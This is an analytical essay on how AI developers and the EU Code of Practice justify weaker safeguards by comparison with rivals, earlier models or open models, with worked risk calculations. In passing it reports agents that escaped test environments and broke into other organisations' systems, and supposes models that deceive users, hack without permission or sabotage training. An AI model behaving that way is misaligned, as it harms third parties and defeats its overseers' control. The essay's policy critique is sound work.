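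Although the clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, the company strengthened them in those months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety reviews at each stage of development, pauses in training, and the decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's standards.

### How Anthropic's exception became its general approach

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, had only a narrow exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor behaving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help with the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

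In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this into a footnote about competitors in general. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would then add only a small amount of risk. This was looser than the clause OpenAI wrote six months later, because the rival did not need to have passed the threshold yet and Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective. But Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause includes no duty to seek regulation.

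Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions described a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards that kept risk acceptable, which implied that the company would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards. Version 3 dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

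Anthropic's old policy required security against the theft of model weights by hostile states once models became capable enough. The new policy lists this only among its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They add that Anthropic used to start with a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors had less. It now starts with a lower level and will raise it if competitors have more or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

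This matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Under the old policy, a company without information about its rivals would have had to keep the stronger safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic has to delay only if it has "strong evidence" that its rivals follow good practice or "clear evidence" that it is ahead of them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

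The new policy does have a procedure for arguments from marginal risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards, for each type of danger and overall. It must admit when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must also cover:

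- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how far that comparison affected its assessment
- what good comes from keeping its models available or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust is a separate body that helps choose the board's members.

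This is considerably better than letting a company use the argument without disclosing it. Readers of the report would learn that the company believes the total danger is high, and people outside management would have to agree before it went ahead. But the policy gives judgements about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would presumably decide whether marginal risk played a major or minor role. If the role was minor, only that officer and the chief executive need to approve. Anthropic could remove this problem by requiring the board and the trust to approve every report that uses the argument.

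Anthropic also made two promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But a single competitor with weak safeguards could release Anthropic from both promises. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models, four with excellent safeguards and one with almost none. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors can make the argument.

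Anthropic could still choose to wait. In April 2026 it added a statement that it might pause in other cases. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, says the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

### Comparisons at other companies

In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind warned that it might adopt its safety measures only if others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025 but kept a provision allowing it to adjust security levels when a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It also wrote that some measures benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

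Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use comparison earlier in the process, to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond published research and existing tools such as internet search. Those existing tools might include other AI models.

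The test in Meta's February 2025 policy is the most permissive if read literally. A model reaches the company's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release models on the same day, and either model would let a terrorist carry out the same attack. Neither model would be critical, because the terrorist could use the other one instead, yet the attack would be impossible if neither had been released. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, so the company may well use a more sensible version.

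### What a company would have to know about its rival

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival has to show that the rival's model has crossed the danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies have trouble with the first of these even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have only press releases and test scores, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

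Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. A rival may keep some of them secret, and a tester who sends requests to the model cannot see measures that the developer took before release. Companies also lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that in late 2026 OpenAI described its recent pause in training as the kind of safety decision it makes without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company that does not know this could not "rigorously confirm" anything about a rival's safeguards.

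If a company had an 80% chance of being right about each of the three points, and its mistakes were independent, it would have only a 51% chance of being right about all three. In practice, its mistakes would probably lean towards weaker safeguards, because those save the company money.

Outside assessors could make the comparison more reliable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire extensive access to its models, code and monitoring systems. If one assessor used the same tests at several companies and published the results, each company would have much better evidence about the others. But these agreements cover only OpenAI, and the four firms will study different things.

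### When misuse moves from one model to another

Even with perfect information, a company would have to show that its own safeguards no longer protect anyone. The usual argument is that a would-be terrorist whom the company blocks will use a rival's unprotected model instead.

Suppose 100 people ask a company's model for help with an attack, and its safeguards block 90. The number of people the safeguards really keep from getting help is

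90 × (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share of blocked people who go on to get equally good help elsewhere. If all of them do, the safeguards protect nobody and the company could remove them without adding to the risk. If two-thirds of them do, the safeguards keep 30 people from getting help. Removing them would raise the number who get it from 70 to 100.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same, assuming that the two models are equally capable:

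- Awareness: people who want to do harm must know that the riskier model exists and can help them. They doubt that this always holds, since information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. An attacker may also prefer a famous model to a more capable one he has never heard of.
- Low switching costs: it must be easy to move to the other model. This is probably true in most cases, but an open model can need expensive hardware and some skill to run.
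- No complementarity: using both models must give no advantage over using one. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths. One might be better at planning a project and the other at writing the software for it.

The first two conditions determine *s*, which a company could estimate by experiment. It could recruit people with no special knowledge of AI, give them a harmless task that its model refuses, and count how many find and use a less protected model within a month. If nearly everyone did, the argument for weaker safeguards would be much stronger. None of the policies requires a test like this.

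Substitution can also fail when every blocked person tries the other model. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past one company's safeguards and a 50% chance of getting past its rival's. If these chances are independent, an attacker who tries both succeeds 52.5% of the time. If the first company then weakens its safeguards until the chance of getting past them is 45%, they are still stronger than its rival's, but the attacker's overall chance rises to 72.5% because he now has two good chances instead of one. His overall chance would be 50% both before and after the change only if everyone who could get past the first company's safeguards could also get past the rival's.

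The argument is therefore strongest when the rival has no safeguards, as with an open model whose safeguards someone has already removed. It is much less convincing when the rival's safeguards are only weaker than the company's own, the situation the company clauses mainly cover.

If several companies had similar rules, each would estimate the effect of lowering its own safeguards while assuming that the others kept theirs. A single careless newcomer could then lead all of them to lower their safeguards within weeks, and none of their estimates would include the combined effect.

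### Why accidents grow with the number of users

Attackers look for a model with weaker safeguards, but someone in a mental health crisis mostly talks to the chatbot already on their phone. If that chatbot handles the conversation badly, a worse chatbot at another company does not reduce the harm.

Suppose company A has 300 million users and company B has 100 million. A's safeguards keep serious mental health harm to 1 case a year per million users, while B's weaker ones allow 4. That makes 300 cases a year among A's users and 400 among B's, or 700 in all. A then relaxes its safeguards until its rate reaches 3 cases per million. Its users now have 900 cases a year, and the total for both companies nearly doubles to 1,300, even though A's rate is still lower than B's.

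The calculation changes slightly if relaxed safeguards make A's chatbot more popular. If 50 million people moved from B to A, they would be a little safer than before, and the total would be 1,250 cases. Even if all of B's users moved to A, there would still be 1,200 cases, far more than 700.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their clauses for severe or catastrophic harm, so neither clause justifies relaxing safeguards against ordinary accidents. But some safeguards protect against both kinds of harm. A company that cut back its monitoring of conversations because rivals did not monitor for weapons would also lose a way of noticing users in distress. A second careless company likewise adds to the risk of a model escaping human control, and the escaped systems might interact.

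### Three developers and one intolerable total

The gap between a small contribution and a terrible total is widest when one success decides everything. In a fuller version of the earlier three-developer example, several companies are trying to build an AI system so powerful that the first one built determines what happens to the world and prevents any later rivals. Each company has an independent 80% chance of building such a system, and each system has a 90% chance of being unsafe. With *n* companies, the risk of disaster is

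(1 − 0.2^*n*) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Risk of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

As before, each of the three companies can truthfully say that it adds little risk, here less than three percentage points. A regulator that allowed every company below that threshold would allow all three and accept an 89% chance of disaster.

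The figures are invented, and the result assumes, among other things, that the companies succeed or fail independently. If they all use the same technology, they may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, the risk would be 72% with any number of companies, and the second and third would add nothing. Correlation therefore makes each company's marginal risk look smaller, but it doesn't make the situation safe.

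Another assumption is that extra competition does not make anyone less careful. If a third company made everyone rush, raising each system's chance of being unsafe from 90% to 95%, the total would be 94.2%. The third company would have added 7.8 percentage points instead of 2.9, mostly by changing how its competitors behaved. A company that looked only at its own models would miss this effect.

The calculation also treats the other companies' decisions as fixed. The risk falls by 2.9 points if one company withdraws alone, and by 89.3 if all three do. If one company's withdrawal has a 10% chance of leading the other two to withdraw as well, the expected reduction in risk is 0.1 × 89.3 + 0.9 × 2.9, or about 11.5 points, four times the figure that ignores its influence. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of the disagreement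 between the two sides is about whether those risks really are unavoidable.

### The moral and legal objections

Critics of marginal risk also object on moral grounds. "Everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, such as for driving slightly above the speed limit in fast traffic, but few people would accept it from someone who endangers other people's lives. The critics give the example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were just as careless.

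The example is persuasive, but it isn't a good test of marginal risk, because when each risk is only 1%, a second laboratory adds almost as much danger as the first, and both would fail a comparison with the baseline. A better test is a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man who has announced that he will murder his wife. If the shopkeeper had refused, the man would certainly have gone to the gun shop next door. The sale adds nothing to the risk, yet most people would still think the shopkeeper had done something terribly wrong. If they are right, causing no extra harm is not always enough to justify an action.

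Someone who judges actions only by their results could reply that the shopkeeper's refusal would have saved nobody, and that we condemn him because people who sell guns to murderers usually do cause deaths. Even on that view, letting every shop sell to murderers as long as the shop next door does would be a bad rule. Similarly, an AI company might be justified in weakening its safeguards in an unusual case where keeping them would prevent no harm, but a rule that lets every company do this makes the least careful company the standard for all.

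Williams and colleagues observe that other industries seldom compare themselves with competitors in this way. An airline, for example, would be very unlikely to ask a regulator for weaker safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. They find a similar comparison in virus research, where one more laboratory may seem to add fairly little risk if many already work with the same virus. Unlike AI companies, however, those laboratories are under strict public oversight.

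Courts have faced a related argument. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a miner works at five asbestos mines during his career, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill even if it had taken precautions, because exposure at the other four was more than enough. A court that asked whether he would have been healthy but for one company's conduct would have to find none of the five liable. Some legal systems therefore drop that test when several parties contribute to a harm, and hold each of them liable.

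The analogy fits best when several AI models contribute to one harm, such as a set of sexual images someone made with different programs. It fits less well when an attacker used one model but could have used another, because only one company supplied the help. That company may be in a worse position than the mines, since the harm is easier to trace to it.

A company that weakens its safeguards because of a rival may also find it harder to defend itself in court. It introduced those safeguards because it recognised a danger, so it can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any change publicly, and that acknowledgement would be useful to a victim's lawyers. The legal risk could discourage a company from lowering its safeguards, but it could equally discourage it from disclosing that it had.

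### Whether a careful company should carry on

Anthropic's best reply is that pausing does not make its competitors pause. If a careful developer pauses while others go on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence what happens next. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, has defended the change at greater length. According to Williams and Freund, he thinks sufficient regulation does not look likely and the strongest levels of security are not currently possible.

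The three-developer example shows how this might be true. Suppose two companies would each build a system with a 90% chance of being unsafe, and a third, more careful company would build one with a 50% chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, the risk is 76.1% with all three and 86.4% if the careful company withdraws. By staying in the race, the careful company lowers the risk by about ten percentage points, although its own system would still be extremely dangerous.

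But this argument supports continuing to build AI, not weakening the company's safeguards. The company reduces risk only because it is more careful than the others. If it lowered its standards to theirs, its presence would add 2.9 points of risk instead of removing ten. With these figures, its presence reduces risk only while its own chance of building an unsafe system stays below about 81%.

A defender could reasonably answer that strict safeguards slow a company down, and that a careful company helps nobody if it always finishes last. If somewhat weaker safeguards raised the careful company's chance of finishing first from a third to a half, and its chance of being unsafe from 50% to 55%, the total risk would fall to 71.9%. If they instead raised its chance of being unsafe to 70%, the total risk would be 79.4%, higher than before. A company that makes this argument should therefore be able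 to estimate how much speed it gains and how much safety it gives up.

The defence also fails more easily when the dangers are smaller. Suppose the two ordinary companies have a 20% chance of building an unsafe system and the careful one has a 10% chance. The careful company's presence lowers the total from 19.2% to 16.5%. But if its presence also makes everyone hurry, raising these chances to 25% and 15%, the total becomes 21.5% and the world would be better off without the careful company. An AI company is poorly suited to judge whether it is speeding up its competitors, because it has strong incentives to believe that it isn't.

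Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's change but became more favourable. They thought the company would probably not have paused under the old policy and could have used the policy's footnote to avoid pausing. That option would have tempted it to claim its marginal risk was small whether or not that was true. It seemed better to them for Anthropic to publish its reasoning and drop a promise it was unlikely to keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit reaching a danger threshold, because reaching one could have forced an expensive pause.

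Williams and Freund also object to giving up the pause, which would have been a costly and therefore convincing signal that a leading company thought the danger was serious, and might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company goes on selling the model is much easier to ignore. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation than it has. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports.

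Events since then suggest that a company can pause development for a while without falling far behind its rivals. In 2026 OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom. OpenAI said that its pause hurt it competitively, but both companies were still among the leaders afterwards. This is only modest evidence against Anthropic's argument, which is mainly about longer pauses while less careful companies continue.

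If each company would rather race even when it could trust the others to hold back, only an outside authority can stop them. But if a single project carries a risk as high as 72%, the people running it could die too, and each company may prefer to stop as long as the rest do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each is tempted to chase a hare for fear that the others will leave. Like the hunters, the companies need assurance about each other, and a public promise of the form "we will hold back if you do" can provide some of it.

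Anthropic's promises about competitors have this form, and OpenAI has moved in the same direction. At the end of November 2026, it proposed common standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards adequate before their models passed each new level of ability, so that careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the standards.

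## Models treated as no riskier than an earlier model

A company that compares a new model with one of its own earlier models has the earlier model's weights, test results and record with real users, so it doesn't have to guess at abilities and safeguards as it would with a rival's model. The European Union accepts such comparisons in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and a company whose model passes can skip several safety duties, including tests by outside experts.

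The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, security or society. One way for them to show that they comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The 21 full signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

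### How a model qualifies

The Code calls the older model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The comparison is separate for each risk, so a new model can qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The older model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or the company has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
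- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would take, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The second condition rules out a rival's closed model, so a company can't use this provision in the way OpenAI's clause on competitors allows. Older models can meet the first condition without a full assessment, much as medical devices sold before 1976 could serve as predicates. A statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu when the Code came out lists OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three could be references unless there were specific grounds for concern. This exemption matters less each year,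 since new leading models are much more capable than those of mid-2025 and would fail a comparison with them.

The new model must then pass three tests of its own:

1. The company has looked for ways in which the model could cause the harm, and does not foresee any that differ materially from those of the reference model.
2. On every relevant benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
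3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The benchmarks can be "light-weight", meaning fairly quick to run, but the company must run them to the same standard as its full evaluations and try seriously to bring out everything the model can do. It must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors.

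That margin could be large. If two models answer separate sets of 200 questions and both get about 45% right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them extends nearly ten percentage points in each direction. The new model could be noticeably better at hacking and still appear equal. Giving both models the same questions narrows the interval somewhat, and using thousands of questions narrows it a great deal. A strict regulator could ask for a non-inferiority test, as in drug trials, but the Code doesn't specify a figure, so a company could read it much more loosely.

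### What a company no longer has to do

| Normal duty | What changes if the model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model before release | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report to the AI Office at least every six months, for the company's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
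| Publish a summary of the report where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

The company must still assess the model itself, decide whether its risks are acceptable, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. Its report to the AI Office must explain how both models meet the conditions, and the company must revise that report if the model's abilities or use change materially. The company doesn't have to publish a summary, so the public may never learn that it used the exemption.

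### One comparison, then another

Suppose a company releases model A in January after a full assessment with outside evaluators. A scores 40% on a cybersecurity benchmark and 60% on a biology benchmark. In April the company has model B ready, which scores 41% and 58%. It has good evidence that differences of up to two points are negligible. B has the same design, safeguards and tools as A, and the company foresees no new way for it to cause harm. B qualifies as no riskier than A in both areas, and the company releases it without outside evaluation.

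The result would change if B, unlike A, could also operate a web browser unattended for hours. B might still qualify as no riskier than A for biological weapons. But a browser would give it more chances to attack other computers or escape supervision, so B would probably fail the third test for cyberattacks and loss of control, whatever its scores. The company would then need outside evaluators for those two risks.

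Suppose the company released B without the browser, and in August it finishes model C, which scores 43% in cybersecurity and 59% in biology. C is two points better than B at cybersecurity and three points better than A, so it passes a comparison with B but fails one with A.

The Code is unclear about whether B can be the reference. A reference must have completed the full risk assessment unless it predates the Code. One could argue that B did, because the Code requires that assessment before any model goes on the market and expressly excuses models like B from the outside tests. Nothing in the chapter forbids a similarly safe model from becoming a reference. On this reading, a company could build a chain of small increases in risk like those in medical devices.

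The better reading is that B can't be the reference. If a model such as A loses its status, the Code requires the company either to find another reference for B or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of B's assessment, which implies that B's assessment was incomplete. On this reading, C would have to match A or go through a full assessment, in which the company must decide whether C's risk is acceptable in itself. But a company close to a release date would have reason to prefer the other reading. One added sentence requiring every new reference to have had outside evaluation for the risk in question would remove the doubt.

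The company has six months to act after a reference model loses its status, and B can stay on the market in the meantime. In a longer chain, the delay could double, because the company might take six months to find that B was also unsafe and only then start on C. A sensible regulator would treat a serious problem in A as an immediate reason to doubt both B and C.

Some releases may not need a reference. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, quotes the Commission's view that everything a provider develops from one large initial training run is the same model. If C were only a further-trained version of A, the company would have to decide whether the change materially undermined its earlier reasons for thinking A acceptable. If so, it would need a new assessment before release; otherwise, it could release C under the old one.

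### Security measures and open models

The Code makes a separate comparison for security. Signatories must normally protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

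This is a moving baseline, so an unchanged model can become exempt because another company has published better weights. Samwald and colleagues also don't define "inferior" for a model that is worse at most things and better at one. A specialised biology model might be behind the best open model in mathematics, coding and languages but far ahead of it in designing viruses. A company that judged by overall ability could remove the protection from the weights a terrorist would most want. The exemption makes sense only if the open model is better at everything that matters for the risk.

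It also makes sense only for theft. The Code's security measures are also meant to stop insiders, and models themselves, from sabotaging training or use. Someone who secretly altered a chatbot with 50 million users could do great harm even if a better model were free to download. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes that the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Following the Code does not prove compliance with the Act, so a company that dropped its protections because of an open model would also take a legal risk.

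### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, require safety measures, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only when those aren't enough.

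The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the questions were about security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluation. Providers can skip the outside evaluation for a similarly safe model. By November the companies had replied and the AI Office was studying their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission does not appear to have published a view on chains of reference models by the start of December.

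On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. If an incident gave reasonable grounds to think a model's risks were unacceptable, that model could no longer be a safe reference, and the six-month period would begin for every model that relied on it.

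The incidents also cast doubt on the Code's assumption that companies know their own models well. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also described outside testing as an obligation for very capable models, but the Code can exempt such a model if it resembles an earlier one.

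Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If the official is right, such a model could fall under the Act before its developer has compared it with any reference.

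The AI Office can check a company's comparison using the reasons and sample test outputs the company submits, and it can ask for more. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office may not have enough staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

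### How Anthropic and OpenAI compare their own models

Anthropic also uses comparison to decide when a new model needs its own analysis. Its regular Risk Reports cover all its public models. Between reports, it has to publish an analysis of a newly released model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models already analysed.

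This wording deals with chains more clearly than the Code does, because only models with a published analysis count towards the baseline. If an analysed model scores 100 on some measure of ability, and Anthropic considers ten points significant, a release that scores 106 needs no new analysis. The next release, at 112, does need one because it is 12 points better than the last analysed model, even though it is only six points better than its predecessor.

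But the analysis can appear in a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model. If the card for the model at 106 contained even a brief discussion of the relevant risks, the baseline would rise to 106 and the model at 112 would no longer need a separate analysis. So the rule limits drift only if those discussions are thorough.

For public models, the rule also depends only on ability. A model that is as capable as its predecessor but more willing to deceive its users would not trigger a separate analysis. The next Risk Report would cover it, but that could be up to six months later. Anthropic's current policy leaves more to the company's judgement than its October 2024 policy, which called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods) or after six months of accumulated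 improvements.

Anthropic also rates risk in words. Its 2026 system cards rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. A rule requiring each model to be no riskier than the one before would count that change against Opus 5.5, while a rule accepting any model rated low or lower would pass both. Instead of either rule, Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks.

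Ratings like these are easy to understand but show little about the size of a change. If "low" meant anything from a 0.1% to a 1% chance of disaster, risk could rise almost tenfold from one model to the next without changing the rating, while an increase from 0.09% to 0.11% would change it. A company that wants readers to compare successive models should say how much the risk has changed and why, even if it can give only a rough range.

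OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 shows how the European test might work. o3 could probably have served as the reference model, because it was on the market before the Code came out and OpenAI knew it thoroughly. Even the maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was little or no better than o3 in biology, so gpt-oss might well have passed the test on benchmarks.

It would probably still have failed the third test, because anyone can download gpt-oss and remove its refusals. The Code lists both how a company releases a model and how easily people can remove its safeguards as sources of risk. Two models with nearly the same scores can pose very different risks once released.

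### Is resemblance good enough?

The best argument for the exemption is that expert attention is scarce. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker imagines a company training Anthropic's three model sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can put most of the work into Opus.

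This could save evaluators considerable time. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. At 20 days each, a company that released six models a year and had outsiders test each for the four listed risks would need 480 days of a team's time. If only two of the six were new in kind, it would need 160. The evaluators could spend some of the remaining time testing those two more thoroughly, which would probably find more problems than repeating the same tests on four similar models. The Code also allows for companies that search for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

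This argument is strongest when the new model is clearly weaker than the reference, as a small model usually is compared with the largest in its family. It is less convincing when the two are equally capable but the company trained them differently, because training can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. For example, two models might get the same score on a benchmark by each solving 40% of its hacking puzzles, even though only one of them would break into a server it had no permission to enter.

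The Code requires companies to consider differences in behaviour, but only those they know about or could reasonably foresee. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they find problems the company has missed. The exemption removes this check in cases where the company's own tests have missed a dangerous change. If 100 new models each have a dangerous change in behaviour and the company's tests find 80 of them, those 80 fail the comparison. The other 20 look like their predecessors, so they can qualify for the exemption. Outside evaluators who could have caught half of those 20 never test them.

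The harm from this exemption depends on how often a model that seems similar turns out to be dangerously different. If that happens once in a thousand releases, the effort saved probably far outweighs the added risk, but the exemption is reckless if it happens once in twenty. The AI Office could estimate the rate by having outsiders evaluate a random sample of exempt models each year. Companies would also have a reason to make their comparisons carefully, since any exempt model could be chosen.

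Benchmarks also can't show how people will use a model after its release. A company that later gives the model new tools must revise its report if the change is material, despite the exemption. Growth in use is easier to overlook. The Code lists the number of users as a source of risk, but a model with the same scores as its predecessor and ten times as many users would pass every benchmark. The company would have to recognise the growth as a reason to think the risk had increased.

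Even with these weaknesses, the provision is much stricter than the US rule for medical devices or the company clauses on competitors. The reference has to be a model the company knows in detail and has no reason to think unsafe, and it can later lose its status as a reference. The hardest part to justify is the loss of free access for outside evaluators after release. Letting researchers examine a model that is already on sale doesn't delay anything, and they might find the change in behaviour the company missed.

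## Cheaper models with unchanged abilities

A company can multiply a model's users by cutting its price, without improving the model. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, then the company's best public model, at a fifth of the price. Astra cost $10 per million tokens (chunks of text) read and $50 per million written, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10. If the cheaper model can do nothing that Astra couldn't, a test for new dangerous abilities will find none. But total harm also depends on how much people use the model, and they could use it several times as much at a fifth of the price.

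### How much use grows when the price falls

Economists describe the response of use to price with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity ε stays constant, then

new use ÷ old use = (old price ÷ new price)^ε

An 80% cut makes the old price five times the new one, so use grows by a factor of 5^ε:

| Elasticity | Use after the cut | Spending after the cut | Fall in risk per use that keeps total harm level |
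|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45% of before | 55% |
| 1 | 5 times | Unchanged | 80% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 2.2 times | 91% |

With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same money and get five times as much work done. Each use must then be five times safer to keep total harm the same. A rule that required the cheaper model only to be as safe per use as the expensive one would allow total harm to rise fivefold.

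A few studies have measured this elasticity. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. They estimated short-run elasticities just above one and saw limited scope for a Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Their conclusion is reasonable for spending, which barely changes when the elasticity is close to one. But it is not reassuring about accidents, which rise with the number of uses. With an elasticity of 1.1, an 80% price cut would raise use almost sixfold.

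OpenRouter's own report, *State of AI* (2025), found a far weaker relationship. Models that were 10% cheaper had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which would mean an 80% price cut raises use by about a tenth. But the more expensive models on such a marketplace are usually better, so comparing different models hides much of the effect of cutting one model's price.

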